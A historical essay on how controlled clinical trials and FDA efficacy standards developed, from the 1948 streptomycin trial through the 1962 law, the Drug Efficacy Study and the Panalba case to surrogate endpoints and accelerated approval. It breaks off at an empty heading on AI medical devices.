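Doctors had been developing the controlled trial for more than 60 years before Congress asked for one. In 1898 the Danish physician Johannes Fibiger gave serum to diphtheria patients who arrived at a Copenhagen hospital on alternate days and ordinary treatment to the rest, in a trial of 484 patients. *A Brief History of the Randomized Controlled Trial* (Meldrum, 2000) reports that the trial had little effect on practice, even in Denmark. Alternation also has a weakness, because a doctor who knows that tomorrow's patients will get the new treatment can delay admitting a promising patient until then.

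Testing treatments on many patients was not enough without a common method. From 1928 to 1935, six American syphilis specialists pooled their patients to compare treatments. They could not agree on common protocols, and they left out the remedies that ordinary doctors used, having already judged them ineffective. The work produced plenty of data, but other doctors accepted little of what it found.

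Between 1932 and 1937, Harry Gold and colleagues at Cornell University ran blinded tests comparing drugs for angina, the chest pain caused by heart disease, with placebos. Blinding kept expectations from biasing the results, but the patients on placebo could still happen to be healthier than those on the drug. Preventing that bias required random assignment, which the statistician Ronald Fisher argued for in *The Design of Experiments* (1935).

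The Medical Research Council's *Streptomycin treatment of pulmonary tuberculosis* (1948) combined these elements in Britain. Streptomycin was a new antibiotic that killed tuberculosis bacteria in test tubes and guinea pigs, but Britain could afford very little of it. Researchers needed no control group for tuberculous meningitis, because it had killed almost everyone who caught it and any recovery was enough evidence that the drug worked. They did need one for tuberculosis of the lungs, because even very ill patients often got better without the drug. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed using the shortage to run a fair comparison.

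The MRC streptomycin trial took patients aged 15 to 30 with recent, rapidly advancing disease in both lungs. Crofton (2004), who coordinated the trial at one of the hospitals, described the procedure in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy*. A doctor sent a patient's details to a central office, which decided whether the patient was eligible. Each hospital had one numbered series of envelopes for men and another for women. Each envelope held a card marked S for streptomycin or C for control, in an order set by random numbers. Staff opened the next envelope only after the office had accepted the patient, so nobody could steer healthier patients towards the drug. Both groups had bed rest, the standard treatment. Three specialists graded the monthly chest X-rays without knowing who had received streptomycin.

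Within six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin (7%) had died, compared with 14 of the 52 on bed rest alone (27%). Crofton gives 15 deaths in the bed-rest group, but Armitage (2009), in *A statistical note on the analysis of the 1948 MRC streptomycin trial*, calculates that the death rate was 3.70 times as high without the drug, which matches 14. Armitage also gives a chi-square of 7.38, which means that if streptomycin had no effect, a gap that large would appear in fewer than one such trial in a hundred.

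The trial also revealed the drug's main weakness, which was resistance. From about the fourth month, many patients on streptomycin got worse again as their bacteria became resistant to it. At six months, laboratories could still grow the bacteria from 47 of the 55 patients. By the end of the year, on Crofton's figures, 12 patients on the drug and 24 in the control group had died. The council cut treatment from six months to four, and later trials showed that combining streptomycin with a second drug worked much better. A doctor who wrote to the manufacturer after three months would have reported a success and missed the resistance.

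An American trial of the same drug shows how hard this was to copy. The Veterans Administration, which ran hospitals for former soldiers, began its study in June 1946 with far more patients and better supplies. To recruit enough patients, its researchers gave up the untreated control group and used past cases for comparison. As streptomycin became more plentiful, doctors strayed from the protocol and let their own judgement influence who entered the study. Meldrum concludes that the trial did not produce evidence others could generalise from. American researchers knew how to run a better trial, since the US Public Health Service ran a more rigorous one in the same years.

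### What companies submitted

Ordinary practice lagged far behind. According to Junod, Ross estimated in *The use of controls in medical research* (1951) that 45% of clinical trials had no control group. The other 55% were not necessarily good trials, since a study counted as controlled might compare patients with last year's cases or let the doctor choose who received the drug.

Some drugs went through serious trials in the following decade. Junod writes that companies used increasingly advanced methods, and sometimes data on tens of thousands of patients, to win approval for treatments for high blood pressure, tuberculosis and cancer, and for the contraceptive pill in 1960. The US National Institutes of Health opened a research hospital in 1952 and funded many investigators elsewhere.

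Kefauver's Senate hearings, which opened at the end of the 1950s, were at first about prices, but they also revealed how rare such work was. Companies defended their profits by pointing to the high cost of research, including clinical trials, and the senators began to ask what that research involved. William Goodrich, the FDA lawyer who had seen the testimonials in company files, later said that the industry "stepped right into the bear trap". A former medical director of the drug company Squibb agreed that most research fails, but complained that companies "market so many of their failures". Other experts testified that most new drugs were no better than old ones and that companies usually began selling them before anyone had published a clinical study. Lasagna told the senators that adequately controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find".

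Kefauver's staff also found an antibiotic advertisement with two chest X-rays that seemed to show a patient getting better. According to Healy, the pictures came from two different people, neither of whom had taken the drug.

Many doctors agreed that drugs should work but did not think it took an experiment to find out whether they did. When Kefauver asked why the American Medical Association opposed a requirement to prove efficacy, its witness, a Dr Hussey, replied that existing practice already made efficacy a condition. Healy's explanation is that doctors gave patients a new drug before it went on sale, saw them improve, and took that as proof that it worked.

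People inside the FDA described much the same thing as the witnesses, who were likely to pick the worst examples at a hostile hearing. Kelsey was "quite shocked" by some of the work companies submitted. Temple, who joined the agency in 1972 and read many of the older studies, called most of them "inadequate beyond belief". Often the researchers had written no protocol, and they almost never had a statistical plan. Without a plan, a company can look through its results for any outcome that happened to improve and present it as the purpose of the study.

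Choosing which outcome to measure was a problem even for drugs whose efficacy seemed obvious. Lasagna agreed at the hearings that the FDA had evaluated the efficacy of antibiotics and diabetes drugs satisfactorily. Antibiotics kill bacteria in a dish, and diabetes drugs lower blood sugar. Healy notes that about ten years later, a large independent trial found more deaths among patients on tolbutamide, one of the first diabetes pills, than among those on other treatments, even though tolbutamide lowered blood sugar. Reviewers in 1962 could reproduce and agree on blood sugar measurements, but no trial had shown that patients whose blood sugar fell lived longer.

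### Who read the applications

When Kelsey arrived, 12 or 13 medical officers reviewed new drug applications, several of them half-time. FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* calls them "just a handful". The government paid less than private practice, and many physicians disliked desk work. The agency relied on young doctors just out of hospital training, who reviewed applications for half the day while they built up a practice in town. Other reviewers left for drug companies, which wanted the same skills.

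Companies filed roughly 400 applications a year between 1956 and 1962. A dozen or so medical officers shared them, so each received more than 30 new files a year, plus those that companies revised and resubmitted. The files were short compared with later ones, which ran to 150 or 200 volumes. The thalidomide application ran to four, each about the size of a city telephone directory. Kelsey did not feel swamped at first, and the pressure came from the deadline. Staff sent a reminder for every file on the fifty-ninth day, and Kelsey had heard that one drug had gone through because nobody replied in time.

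A chemist, a pharmacologist and a medical officer reviewed each application, but they worked in separate parts of the agency, and the pharmacologists were in another building. "We were not much of a team," Kelsey said. New medical officers learned much of their job from the chemists, including how to cite the right section of the law in a letter to a company. The FDA had people from most of the relevant disciplines, but it had few of them, and they had little common training in how to judge a trial. Kelsey had a doctorate in pharmacology and a medical degree, and had reviewed papers for the American Medical Association. A half-time reviewer fresh from hospital training might have read the thalidomide file Kelsey was given and thought it an easy case, as her supervisors did.

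The table compares what leading researchers knew, what companies and the FDA usually did, and what federal rules required, just before the efficacy law passed in October 1962.

| Part of drug testing | Known | Practised | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal-dose and long-term animal tests | Yes | Mostly, though some companies skipped them before human use | Partly: "reasonably applicable" safety tests before sale, none before human trials |
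| Tests for birth defects | Partly | Rarely | No |
| Pharmacokinetics | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Control groups, random assignment and blinding | Yes | In a minority of drug studies | No |
| Outcomes and analysis planned in advance | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Expert review | Yes | Partly: 12 or 13 medical officers, some half-time | Yes, but a drug could go on sale if the FDA missed its deadline |

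## How the 1962 efficacy law got its scientific content, 1962 to 1984

The law that Congress passed in October 1962 required companies to prove their drugs worked, but it did not define a good trial. The FDA ruled on new drugs for most of the next eight years without a written definition. It produced one only after it had tried to take old drugs off the market and their makers had gone to court.

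### The words Congress chose

An early Senate version of the bill called for "substantial evidence" that a drug worked but did not define the term, which President Kennedy thought inadequate. The Senate Judiciary Committee, by then worried about thalidomide, added a definition. Substantial evidence would mean "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug would do what its label claimed. *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, traces the definition's history.

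The committee rejected a stricter test that would have required most qualified experts to support a claim. It expected experts to disagree often and did not want disagreement alone to block a drug. A former FDA chief counsel, whom Junod cites, placed "substantial" evidence between a scintilla and a preponderance. Congress was stricter about the kind of evidence, and the FDA could reject a claim if the studies were inadequate or poorly controlled, the investigators were unqualified, or their conclusions did not follow from their data.

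Drug companies accepted this wording. The president of Eli Lilly, who also chaired the industry's trade association, had already told the senators that companies should submit substantial evidence that a drug worked. Junod, drawing on a journalist's account of the final negotiations, writes that the industry did not appreciate what "adequate and well-controlled" would come to mean. A lawyer for the FDA's parent department recognized the wording's importance at once and said it "gives us all kinds of power".

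The law also stopped drugs from going on sale just because the FDA had not acted on their applications. The agency now had 180 days to approve or disapprove each one. Congress treated drugs that had passed the old safety review as approved, but gave their makers two years to gather evidence that the drugs worked. After that, the FDA could withdraw any that lacked it.

### Human trials in phases

In January 1963 the FDA issued the rules for experimental drugs that it had proposed the previous August. Before giving a drug to anyone, a company now had to send the agency information on the drug's composition and manufacture, the animal results, the investigators' qualifications and the plan for the first human study. *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation* adds that companies had to wait 30 days before starting, so that officials could review the submission. The law also required researchers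 to obtain patients' consent, with some exceptions. Senator Jacob Javits had pressed for this because many Americans had taken thalidomide without knowing it was experimental.

The 1963 rules also divided human testing into phases. In phase 1 today, researchers give the drug to some 20 to 80 people, mainly to learn about side effects at different doses. Phase 2 is the first controlled test of whether the drug works, usually in no more than a few hundred patients. Phase 3, with several hundred to several thousand patients, is meant to show whether the benefits outweigh the risks and to supply the information on the label. Each phase limits how many people a bad drug can harm before researchers know more about it.

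At first, the FDA gave companies little help in designing these trials. Some officials feared that they could not judge a study's results neutrally if they had helped plan it. Companies often learned what the agency wanted from a letter explaining why their application had failed.

### Four thousand old drugs

The larger task was to find out whether the drugs already on sale worked. The FDA had let 9,457 applications take effect between 1938 and 1962, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973), and some 4,000 of the drugs were still on the market. Thousands more had never gone through the FDA, because their makers relied on their similarity to a drug that had. The agency's reviewers were fully occupied with new applications, so in June 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, to run what became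 the Drug Efficacy Study.

The Academy appointed 30 panels of six specialists, each covering a field of treatment. Two of them had about 300 heart and circulation products to review, according to *Cardiovascular Drugs*, a 1970 editorial. The panels worked from FDA files, published research, their members' expertise and material the manufacturers submitted, and ran no trials of their own.

Companies had 60 days to respond to the call for evidence. The National Academy of Sciences' *Federal Register Announcement of 9 July, 1966* asked for the drug's formula and labels, about five to ten key publications, and any unpublished data relevant to the claims. A firm with a good trial could easily have submitted it within those limits. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning sent a list of publications, one unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter for Lutrexin, which it recommended for premature labour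 and threatened miscarriage.

The panels rated each claim separately, since a drug might work for one disease and fail for another. The six ratings were "effective", "effective, but" (with a reservation attached), "probably effective", "possibly effective", "ineffective" and "ineffective as a fixed combination". The last was for products that mixed several drugs without good reason to think that each one contributed.

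Panel members also had to work out what good evidence would look like in their own fields. The final report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Drug Efficacy Study* (1969), includes statements on how to evaluate long-acting drugs for angina, drugs against vomiting, and drug effects on breathing, along with panel members' reflections on testing procedures and training needs. The review therefore produced both verdicts on old products and some of the endpoints and criteria that later reviewers would need.

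### Panalba

The Upjohn Company's Panalba combined the antibiotics tetracycline and novobiocin in one capsule. The Academy's experts objected mainly to the novobiocin, because it often caused rashes and liver trouble and bacteria quickly became resistant to it. Panalba contained half the usual dose. Thirty infectious disease specialists agreed unanimously that Panalba was ineffective as a fixed combination.

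Upjohn could reply that the FDA itself had certified Panalba as safe and effective. Since 1945 a separate law had required the agency to certify each batch of certain antibiotics for safety and efficacy. The FDA first certified Upjohn's combinations in 1956 and went on to pass more than 2,400 batches. It could therefore demand efficacy for these products well before 1962, but this power had not led to a controlled trial showing that the second antibiotic helped.

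In December 1968 the agency announced that it meant to remove the combinations and invited Upjohn to send evidence. Upjohn replied that it had no new controlled data and that a suitable study would take about two years. The FDA revoked the certificates in May 1969. Upjohn sued, and in July a federal judge in Michigan blocked the order until the agency had ruled on the company's objections.

A second court had stopped a similar attempt against another company's product. If every manufacturer could insist on a full hearing, with witnesses and cross-examination, the FDA would need decades to deal with 4,000 drugs. To avoid this, Herbert Ley, who ran the FDA's medical bureau and then the agency, backed a regulation that would state what an adequate and well-controlled study had to contain. A company that could not cite such a study would get no hearing, because there would be nothing to decide.

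The agency published the regulation on 19 September 1969, the same day as its final order against Panalba. The Sixth Circuit upheld the order in February 1970, in *The Upjohn Company, Petitioner, v. Robert H. Finch*. Upjohn had submitted 54 documents, many of them testimonials. The FDA found only three studies with even partial controls, and none covered the full range of claims.

The company also argued from experience, saying that 23,000 physicians regularly prescribed Panalba, that patients had taken more than 750 million doses, and that its combination drugs earned over $30 million a year. The judges held that commercial success and wide acceptance among doctors did not amount to substantial evidence. On this view, the 750 million doses could not show whether Panalba was effective because there was no comparison group. A good trial with a few hundred patients might have settled the question.

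### The 1970 definition

In January 1970 the federal court in Delaware struck down the first version of the general regulation because the FDA had issued it without giving the public a chance to comment. The agency proposed it again in February and received comments from two trade associations, fifteen drug companies and one professor of pharmacology. It published the final version on 8 May.

The rule has five main elements. An invented trial of Panalba helps to show what each one does.

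1. The study needs a clear objective. Researchers might ask whether Panalba cures more patients with a particular infection than tetracycline alone does. "Useful in infections" would be too vague to test.
2. The patients must have the disease, confirmed by laboratory tests where appropriate. Researchers must assign them to groups in a way that minimises bias, and show that the groups are similar in such things as age, sex, severity and other medicines. Otherwise milder cases in the Panalba group could make it look better.
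3. The researchers must explain how they observe and record results, and how they limit bias in both patients and observers. They could put both treatments in identical capsules.
4. The study must compare the drug with something. The rule accepts four comparisons: no treatment, a placebo, another drug known to work, or the documented course of the disease in earlier patients. For Panalba the natural choice would be tetracycline.
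5. The report must summarise how the researchers analysed the data, including any statistical methods. A reader can then check whether the apparent advantage of Panalba could be due to chance.

The drug itself also had to be standardised, so that the results applied to the product on sale.

The trade association conceded that there was little dispute about such principles for future trials. It wanted more time to run new studies and a lower standard, based on clinical experience, for drugs approved before 1962. It also argued that retesting old drugs would waste resources and that there were too few clinical investigators to do it.

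The FDA relaxed some requirements in the May version. The 1969 text had excluded uncontrolled studies as evidence, but the final rule let companies use careful ones to support a controlled trial. It also set deadlines for new studies, which the agency could extend for medical reasons. Officials could waive a criterion that did not reasonably apply if another method would give an acceptable answer.

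The 1969 text required assignment "without bias" but did not mention randomisation, and it set no sample size, significance level or minimum benefit. Junod writes that a company needed positive results from at least two studies to avoid losing its approval without a hearing, but the text gives no number and only uses the plural "investigations". The FDA was still revising its reading of the phrase in its 2026 draft guidance.

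In October 1970 the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware upheld the new rule. The court called the criteria minimal requirements for any valid objective study, and warned that a trial could meet all of them and still be wrong. Researchers might, for example, choose the wrong patients or analyse the data badly. Reviewers could use the rule to decide which studies to discard, but they still needed judgement to assess the rest.

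In the Lutrexin case in 1973, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule and the FDA's refusal of pointless hearings. The justices said the agency could not do its job if it had to hold a hearing on every questionable product. But most of them thought Hynson had submitted enough to justify a hearing, so the FDA could not use the rule to dismiss evidence that deserved a closer look. According to a legal casebook that Junod quotes, the FDA had disposed of dozens of hearing requests by the end of 1971 without finding one that was justified.

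### Counting the failures

Accounts of the Drug Efficacy Study give very different failure rates, partly because they count different things at different dates.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 434 drugs | Drugs effective for every claimed use, among about 4,000 | U.S. Supreme Court |
| 12% | The same measure, in an account of about 3,400 formulations | FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* |
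| About 7% | Drugs that the panels rated ineffective, alone or as fixed combinations | U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware |
| More than 1,000 | Ineffective drugs and combinations that the follow-up programme removed | Junod |
| About one-third | Drugs approved from 1938 to 1962 that the FDA finally judged ineffective | FDA |

The 12% figure counts only drugs that passed on every claim, so it does not mean that the other 88% were useless. A drug with four good claims and one bad one would fail this count. The formulations averaged nearly five claims each. If each claim had a 60% chance of passing, independently of the others, only about 8% of drugs with five claims would pass on all of them.

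The Supreme Court's opinion reports that 70% of about 16,500 claims lacked substantial evidence, while the FDA's account reports that 40% of about 16,000 uses were rated less than "effective". The two may have treated the middle ratings differently, but neither source explains the difference.

The removal figures are more consistent. A thousand products out of 3,400 is 29%, or nearly a third. Some accounts instead mention about 600 medicines. That cannot be a count of active ingredients, since the 4,000 formulations contained only about 300. It may count several forms of one medicine as one, or include only removals up to an earlier date.

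The share of drugs judged ineffective rose from 7% to about a third because the middle ratings were temporary, and the FDA eventually had to call each drug effective or ineffective. To decide, it analysed further data, designed trials where necessary, and went through hearings and lawsuits. By 1984 it had completed 98% of the work. "Ineffective" was a legal verdict meaning that a company had not supplied substantial evidence that its drug worked. Some of those drugs may have helped patients in ways nobody had properly tested.

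### Rules for particular diseases, tablets and laboratories

The 1970 rule applied to every kind of drug, so it could not specify how long to treat depression or how to measure the pain of angina. In the late 1970s the FDA worked with outside advisers and companies on nearly 30 guidelines for particular classes of drug. Each described the study designs and data that reviewers expected. Junod also reports that by then the FDA's staff had published hundreds of critiques of the old studies and had learned a good deal from that work about how trials go wrong.

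Trials of one company's tablet did not settle whether another company's would work as well, because two tablets can contain the same amount of a drug but release it into the blood at different rates. In 1971 John Lindenbaum and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that preparations of the heart drug digoxin produced blood levels differing up to sevenfold. The margin between a useful and a poisonous dose of digoxin is narrow, so patients could be at risk when a pharmacist switched brands. Congress's technology advisory agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (1974), convened a panel on the problem in April 1974 and sent Congress the report three months later. The FDA issued its bioavailability rules in 1977.

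All these standards depended on laboratories reporting their work honestly, and a reviewer who applied every rule about study design could still be deceived by a false report. In the mid-1970s FDA inspectors found serious problems in animal studies, some of the worst at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories in Illinois, a large company that tested products for other firms. A jury convicted three of its former officials of fraud in 1983. The appeal decision, *United States v. Keplinger* (1985), describes false reports on animal tests, including tests of the painkiller naproxen.

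The FDA issued its good laboratory practice rules in December 1978. Laboratories that ran animal safety studies had to put one person in charge of each study, follow written procedures, and keep their raw data and specimens. A quality assurance unit separate from the study staff had to inspect the work. Inspectors could then check a study's report against its records.

Supervision of human trials was also weak. In 1976, thirteen years after the FDA began regulating trials, it still knew too little about what happened in many of them. That year the GAO, Congress's audit office, reported that limited monitoring of trials made regulation less effective, and called for more aggressive enforcement.

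### Did the law create the trials?

Historians disagree about how much of this improvement the law produced. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, gives the FDA a large role in *Reputation and Power* (2010). He argues that its power over the market let it shape the concepts researchers used, including the sequence of trial phases, and that its officials were already working towards an efficacy standard in the 1950s. Harry Marks, in *The Progress of Experiment* (1997), gives more credit to academic doctors who had campaigned for better testing since early in the twentieth century, and to the statisticians who joined them after the Second World War.

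Academic trials would very probably have improved without the efficacy law, because research had plenty of money and trained people. American spending on medical and scientific research rose from $161 million in 1950 to over $2.5 billion in 1968, by Junod's figures. The National Cancer Institute was organising groups of hospitals to run randomised trials of cancer drugs by the mid-1950s. British researchers published the streptomycin trial in 1948, two decades before Parliament made efficacy a condition of sale.

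The weakness of companies' own evidence is harder to explain this way. When Hynson applied to sell Lutrexin in the early 1950s, the FDA told the company that its studies were not well enough controlled to support its claims. The agency still had to allow the drug to be sold because the law covered only safety. Reviewers and researchers already knew what was wrong with such studies, but this had little effect on what companies did. Upjohn still had no adequate trial of Panalba in 1969, 21 years after the streptomycin trial, although it could easily have paid for one.

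It seems that researchers outside the FDA developed most of the method and the law made companies use it. The 1970 rule described its principles as already recognised by the scientific community, and the trade association largely agreed. William Beaver, a clinical pharmacologist at Georgetown University, is credited with the rule's first draft. But the law also affected the method, because reviewers had to settle practical questions that academic researchers could leave open, such as what counted as improvement in each disease. The FDA says that many companies set up rigorous research programmes, with controlled trials, for the first time after 1962. The agency has an interest in saying so, but the old company files support the claim.

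From 1962, and from 1945 for some antibiotics, the FDA could demand proof of efficacy, but companies could plausibly defend testimonials until the agency wrote down what counted as evidence. It could do that fairly quickly in 1969 because the principles were already in textbooks and journals.

### What the law cost

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 law had done patients more harm than good. Peltzman used data from before 1962, mainly on the size of the market, to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. The model predicted about 40 a year, but the actual number was about 16. Peltzman valued the benefits of the missing drugs, subtracted the savings from avoiding useless ones, and estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on Americans' drug purchases.

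Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall around 1960, before the law. Companies may have run short of easy discoveries, and thalidomide would have made them more cautious in any case. The rate of new drugs before the law is also uncertain. The FDA's average of about 20 new active ingredients a year is half Peltzman's prediction, though that average includes the war and the slower 1940s. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain. They found that companies were getting fewer new drugs for their research money in both countries, but the fall was steeper in the United States, which suggests that regulation accounted for part of it.

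Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is also weak because it assumed that doctors would find out when a drug did not work and prescribe it less, so it treated steady demand as a sign of value. Peltzman found little evidence of wasted money by this measure and concluded that the law had saved patients little. Panalba casts doubt on that assumption, because thousands of doctors kept prescribing it for 12 years and its sales would have counted in its favour. The Academy's panels, which looked at studies instead of sales, found many more drugs without good evidence.

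William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, made a different complaint, which became known as the "drug lag". In 1973 he compared Britain with the United States and found that Britain had received more new medicines over the previous decade and had usually received them sooner. By the end of 1976 the widest gaps had narrowed, but American patients were still waiting longer for some treatments for heart disease, ulcers, depression, epilepsy and migraine. Patients can die when a useful heart drug is delayed for several years, and those deaths are much harder to see than the injuries from a bad drug.

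The delay sometimes protected people. Practolol, a heart drug that British doctors began using in 1970, was one of the medicines Americans did not have. It turned out to damage some patients' eyes and cause a dangerous thickening of the membrane lining the abdomen. The manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

The complaints changed how the FDA worked. From the mid-1970s officials became more willing to meet companies after phase 2, before the companies committed to large, expensive trials, and the agency gradually lost its early fear of helping to design them. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency had to meet target dates. According to the FDA, the argument about drug lag then died down.

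## Approving drugs and AI medical devices on substitute measures, 1987 to 2026

The FDA's 1970 rule described how to run a trial but not what it should measure. Deaths and heart attacks matter most to patients, but researchers may have to wait years to see enough of them. A laboratory can detect a change in cholesterol within weeks. Companies have therefore often relied on substitute measures like this, called surrogate endpoints, and the FDA has often accepted them. *Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting FDA Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents* (2014), by Nicholas Downing and colleagues, covers the drugs approved between 2005 and 2012. For about 45% of the approved uses, the FDA relied entirely on trials whose main outcome was a surrogate.

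### The first statin

In August 1987 the FDA approved lovastatin, the first statin. Statins block an enzyme that the liver needs to make cholesterol. The manufacturer, Merck, had shown that lovastatin lowered LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls, by roughly 25 to 40% depending on the dose, but had not shown that patients who took it had fewer heart attacks or lived longer.

FDA reviewers had evidence from older cholesterol drugs and had to judge which of them a statin would resemble. In 1984 the Lipid Research Clinics trial reported on 3,806 men with high cholesterol who had taken either cholestyramine or a placebo for an average of 7.4 years. In the cholestyramine group 155 men had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 187 on placebo. Total deaths hardly differed, with 68 on cholestyramine and 71 on placebo. In a trial of another cholesterol drug, clofibrate,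 non-fatal heart attacks fell but more men died on the drug than on the placebo.

The FDA's judgment proved correct, but confirming it took years. In 1994 Scandinavian researchers reported on 4,444 heart patients who had taken either simvastatin, a later statin, or a placebo for about five years. Of the 2,223 patients on placebo, 256 had died, compared with 182 of the 2,221 on simvastatin. A large trial of lovastatin itself, published in 1998, found fewer heart attacks and other serious coronary events. If the FDA had required such results before approval, Americans would probably have waited until the mid-1990s for a statin.

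Cholesterol has been a poor guide to some other drugs. Pfizer's torcetrapib lowered LDL cholesterol by about 25% and raised HDL, the kind thought to be protective, by 72%. In a trial of about 15,000 people, 93 died on torcetrapib and 59 without it, and Pfizer abandoned the drug. Cerivastatin, a statin approved in 1997, lowered cholesterol as expected but sometimes destroyed muscle tissue. Bayer withdrew it in 2001 after reports of 31 deaths in the United States.

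### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice worked out what a surrogate must do to replace the real outcome in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). If a treatment has no effect on the surrogate, it should have none on the outcome, and if it affects the surrogate, it should affect the outcome too. To check this, let *Z* be the treatment a patient receives, *S* the surrogate measurement and *T* the true outcome. The surrogate has to help predict the outcome:

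P(*T* | *S*) ≠ P(*T*)

And among patients with the same surrogate measurement, the treatment must make no further difference to the outcome:

P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

In other words, the whole effect of the treatment has to pass through the surrogate. Suppose cholesterol falls in 80 of every 100 patients on either of two hypothetical drugs, and in 20 of every 100 on placebo. Drug A has no other effect, but Drug B also damages the heart, causing four extra deaths per 100 patients whether or not their cholesterol falls.

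| Treatment | Death rate if cholesterol falls | Death rate if it stays high | Death rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 5% | 10% | 9% |
| Drug A | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| Drug B | 9% | 14% | 10% |

Drug A meets Prentice's criterion because patients with the same cholesterol result have the same risk whether or not they take it. Drug B does not meet the criterion. A trial that measured only cholesterol would give identical results for the two drugs, although A prevents three deaths per 100 patients and B causes one.

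The criterion is hard to use because researchers can check it only with trials that record both the surrogate and the outcome, the long trials that a surrogate is supposed to replace. Even these trials cannot prove that the treatment has no effect on the outcome beyond what the surrogate captures, and a small trial will often miss such an effect. The result may also not hold for a drug that works differently, as with torcetrapib. Statisticians now often pool many trials and check whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome.

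### The arrhythmia drugs

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the mid-1980s the FDA approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, that suppressed these beats very well. Many doctors prescribed them to survivors whose irregular heartbeats caused no symptoms, expecting to prevent sudden deaths. Some thought it would be unethical to give these patients a placebo.

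The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute tested that expectation in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Researchers recruited patients who had survived a heart attack and averaged at least six extra beats an hour. They first gave every patient a drug to suppress the extra beats, which were the surrogate measure, and kept only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80%. Then they randomly assigned these patients to continue on the drug or switch to a placebo.

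The researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989, after patients had spent an average of ten months in the trial. Debra Echt and colleagues published the full count in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991).

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
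| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

About 8.3% of patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% on placebo, or roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats but could also set off a fatal heart rhythm.

Doctors could hardly have noticed this in their own practice. When a heart attack survivor dies suddenly, heart disease seems to be the cause. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect to lose one or two on the drugs and perhaps one without them. A later analysis of CAST found that patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress were less likely to die anyway, so a doctor who compared patients who responded to the drugs with those who did not would have thought the drugs were saving lives.

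### Approval first, proof later

During CAST, AIDS patients were pressing the FDA to accept more surrogates. Most could not expect to live long enough to benefit from a drug that took years to approve, and in October 1988 activists protested at the agency's headquarters. In 1991 the FDA approved the HIV drug didanosine largely because it raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. The agency wrote a general rule for such approvals in December 1992.

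Under this rule, called accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug for a serious illness before anyone has shown that it helps patients live longer or feel better. The drug must offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments and improve a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must also run further trials to confirm the benefit. If those trials fail, or the company does not carry them out properly, the FDA can withdraw approval through a shortened procedure.

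This arrangement worked well for HIV. Trials of the early drugs produced enough data on virus levels and illness to show that lowering the amount of virus in the blood kept patients healthier. By 2002 the FDA accepted virus levels as grounds for ordinary approval.

Companies have confirmed the benefits of cancer drugs less reliably. Julia Beaver and colleagues at the FDA reviewed the programme's first 25 years in 2018 and counted 93 accelerated approvals of cancer treatments. Companies had confirmed a benefit for 51 of them, after a median of 3.4 years. The FDA or the company had withdrawn 5, and the other 37 were still awaiting confirmation. Bishal Gyawali and colleagues (2019) examined what had counted as confirmation in *Assessment of the Clinical Benefit of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*. Follow-up trials had shown longer survival for only 19 of the 93. For another 39, the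 follow-up trial had again measured a surrogate, which in 19 cases was the same one used for approval.

Carpenter and Ezell give a still lower figure for drugs approved in 2008, 26 of 85 promised studies, but it includes safety studies and other work unrelated to accelerated approval.

When a confirmatory trial failed, the FDA could take years to remove the drug. In 2011 it approved Makena, an injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth early, because a trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks among women given the drug. The FDA was using early birth as a surrogate for harm to the baby. Results published in 2019 from the confirmatory trial, in about 1,700 women, showed that 11.0% of those on the drug and 11.5% of those on placebo gave birth before 35 weeks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The manufacturer contested the FDA's effort to withdraw approval,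 and Makena stayed on sale until April 2023.

In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a company have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. Congress also required companies to report on their progress about every six months and simplified the procedure for withdrawing approval.

### How much evidence the FDA accepts in 2026

The amount of evidence required has changed as well as the kind. Since 1997 the law has let the FDA approve a drug on one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as data on how the drug works or results from similar drugs. Officials generally expected two trials until recently, but the 2026 draft guidance appears to drop that default. A second independent trial cuts a useless drug's maximum chance of passing from 1 in 40 to 1 in 1,600. When there is only one trial, the confirmatory evidence has to make up for that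 difference, and reviewers have no comparable calculation for judging how far it does.

The FDA said in September 2025 that for some very rare genetic diseases, the single trial need not have a separate control group. When a disease has only a few hundred patients in the United States, companies may be unable to run a larger trial.

In 2026, after six decades of judging efficacy, the agency was still approving drugs before important questions about them had been answered. In many cases it had good reasons, and it could usually identify the missing evidence and order a study to collect it.

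### AI devices and diagnostic accuracy

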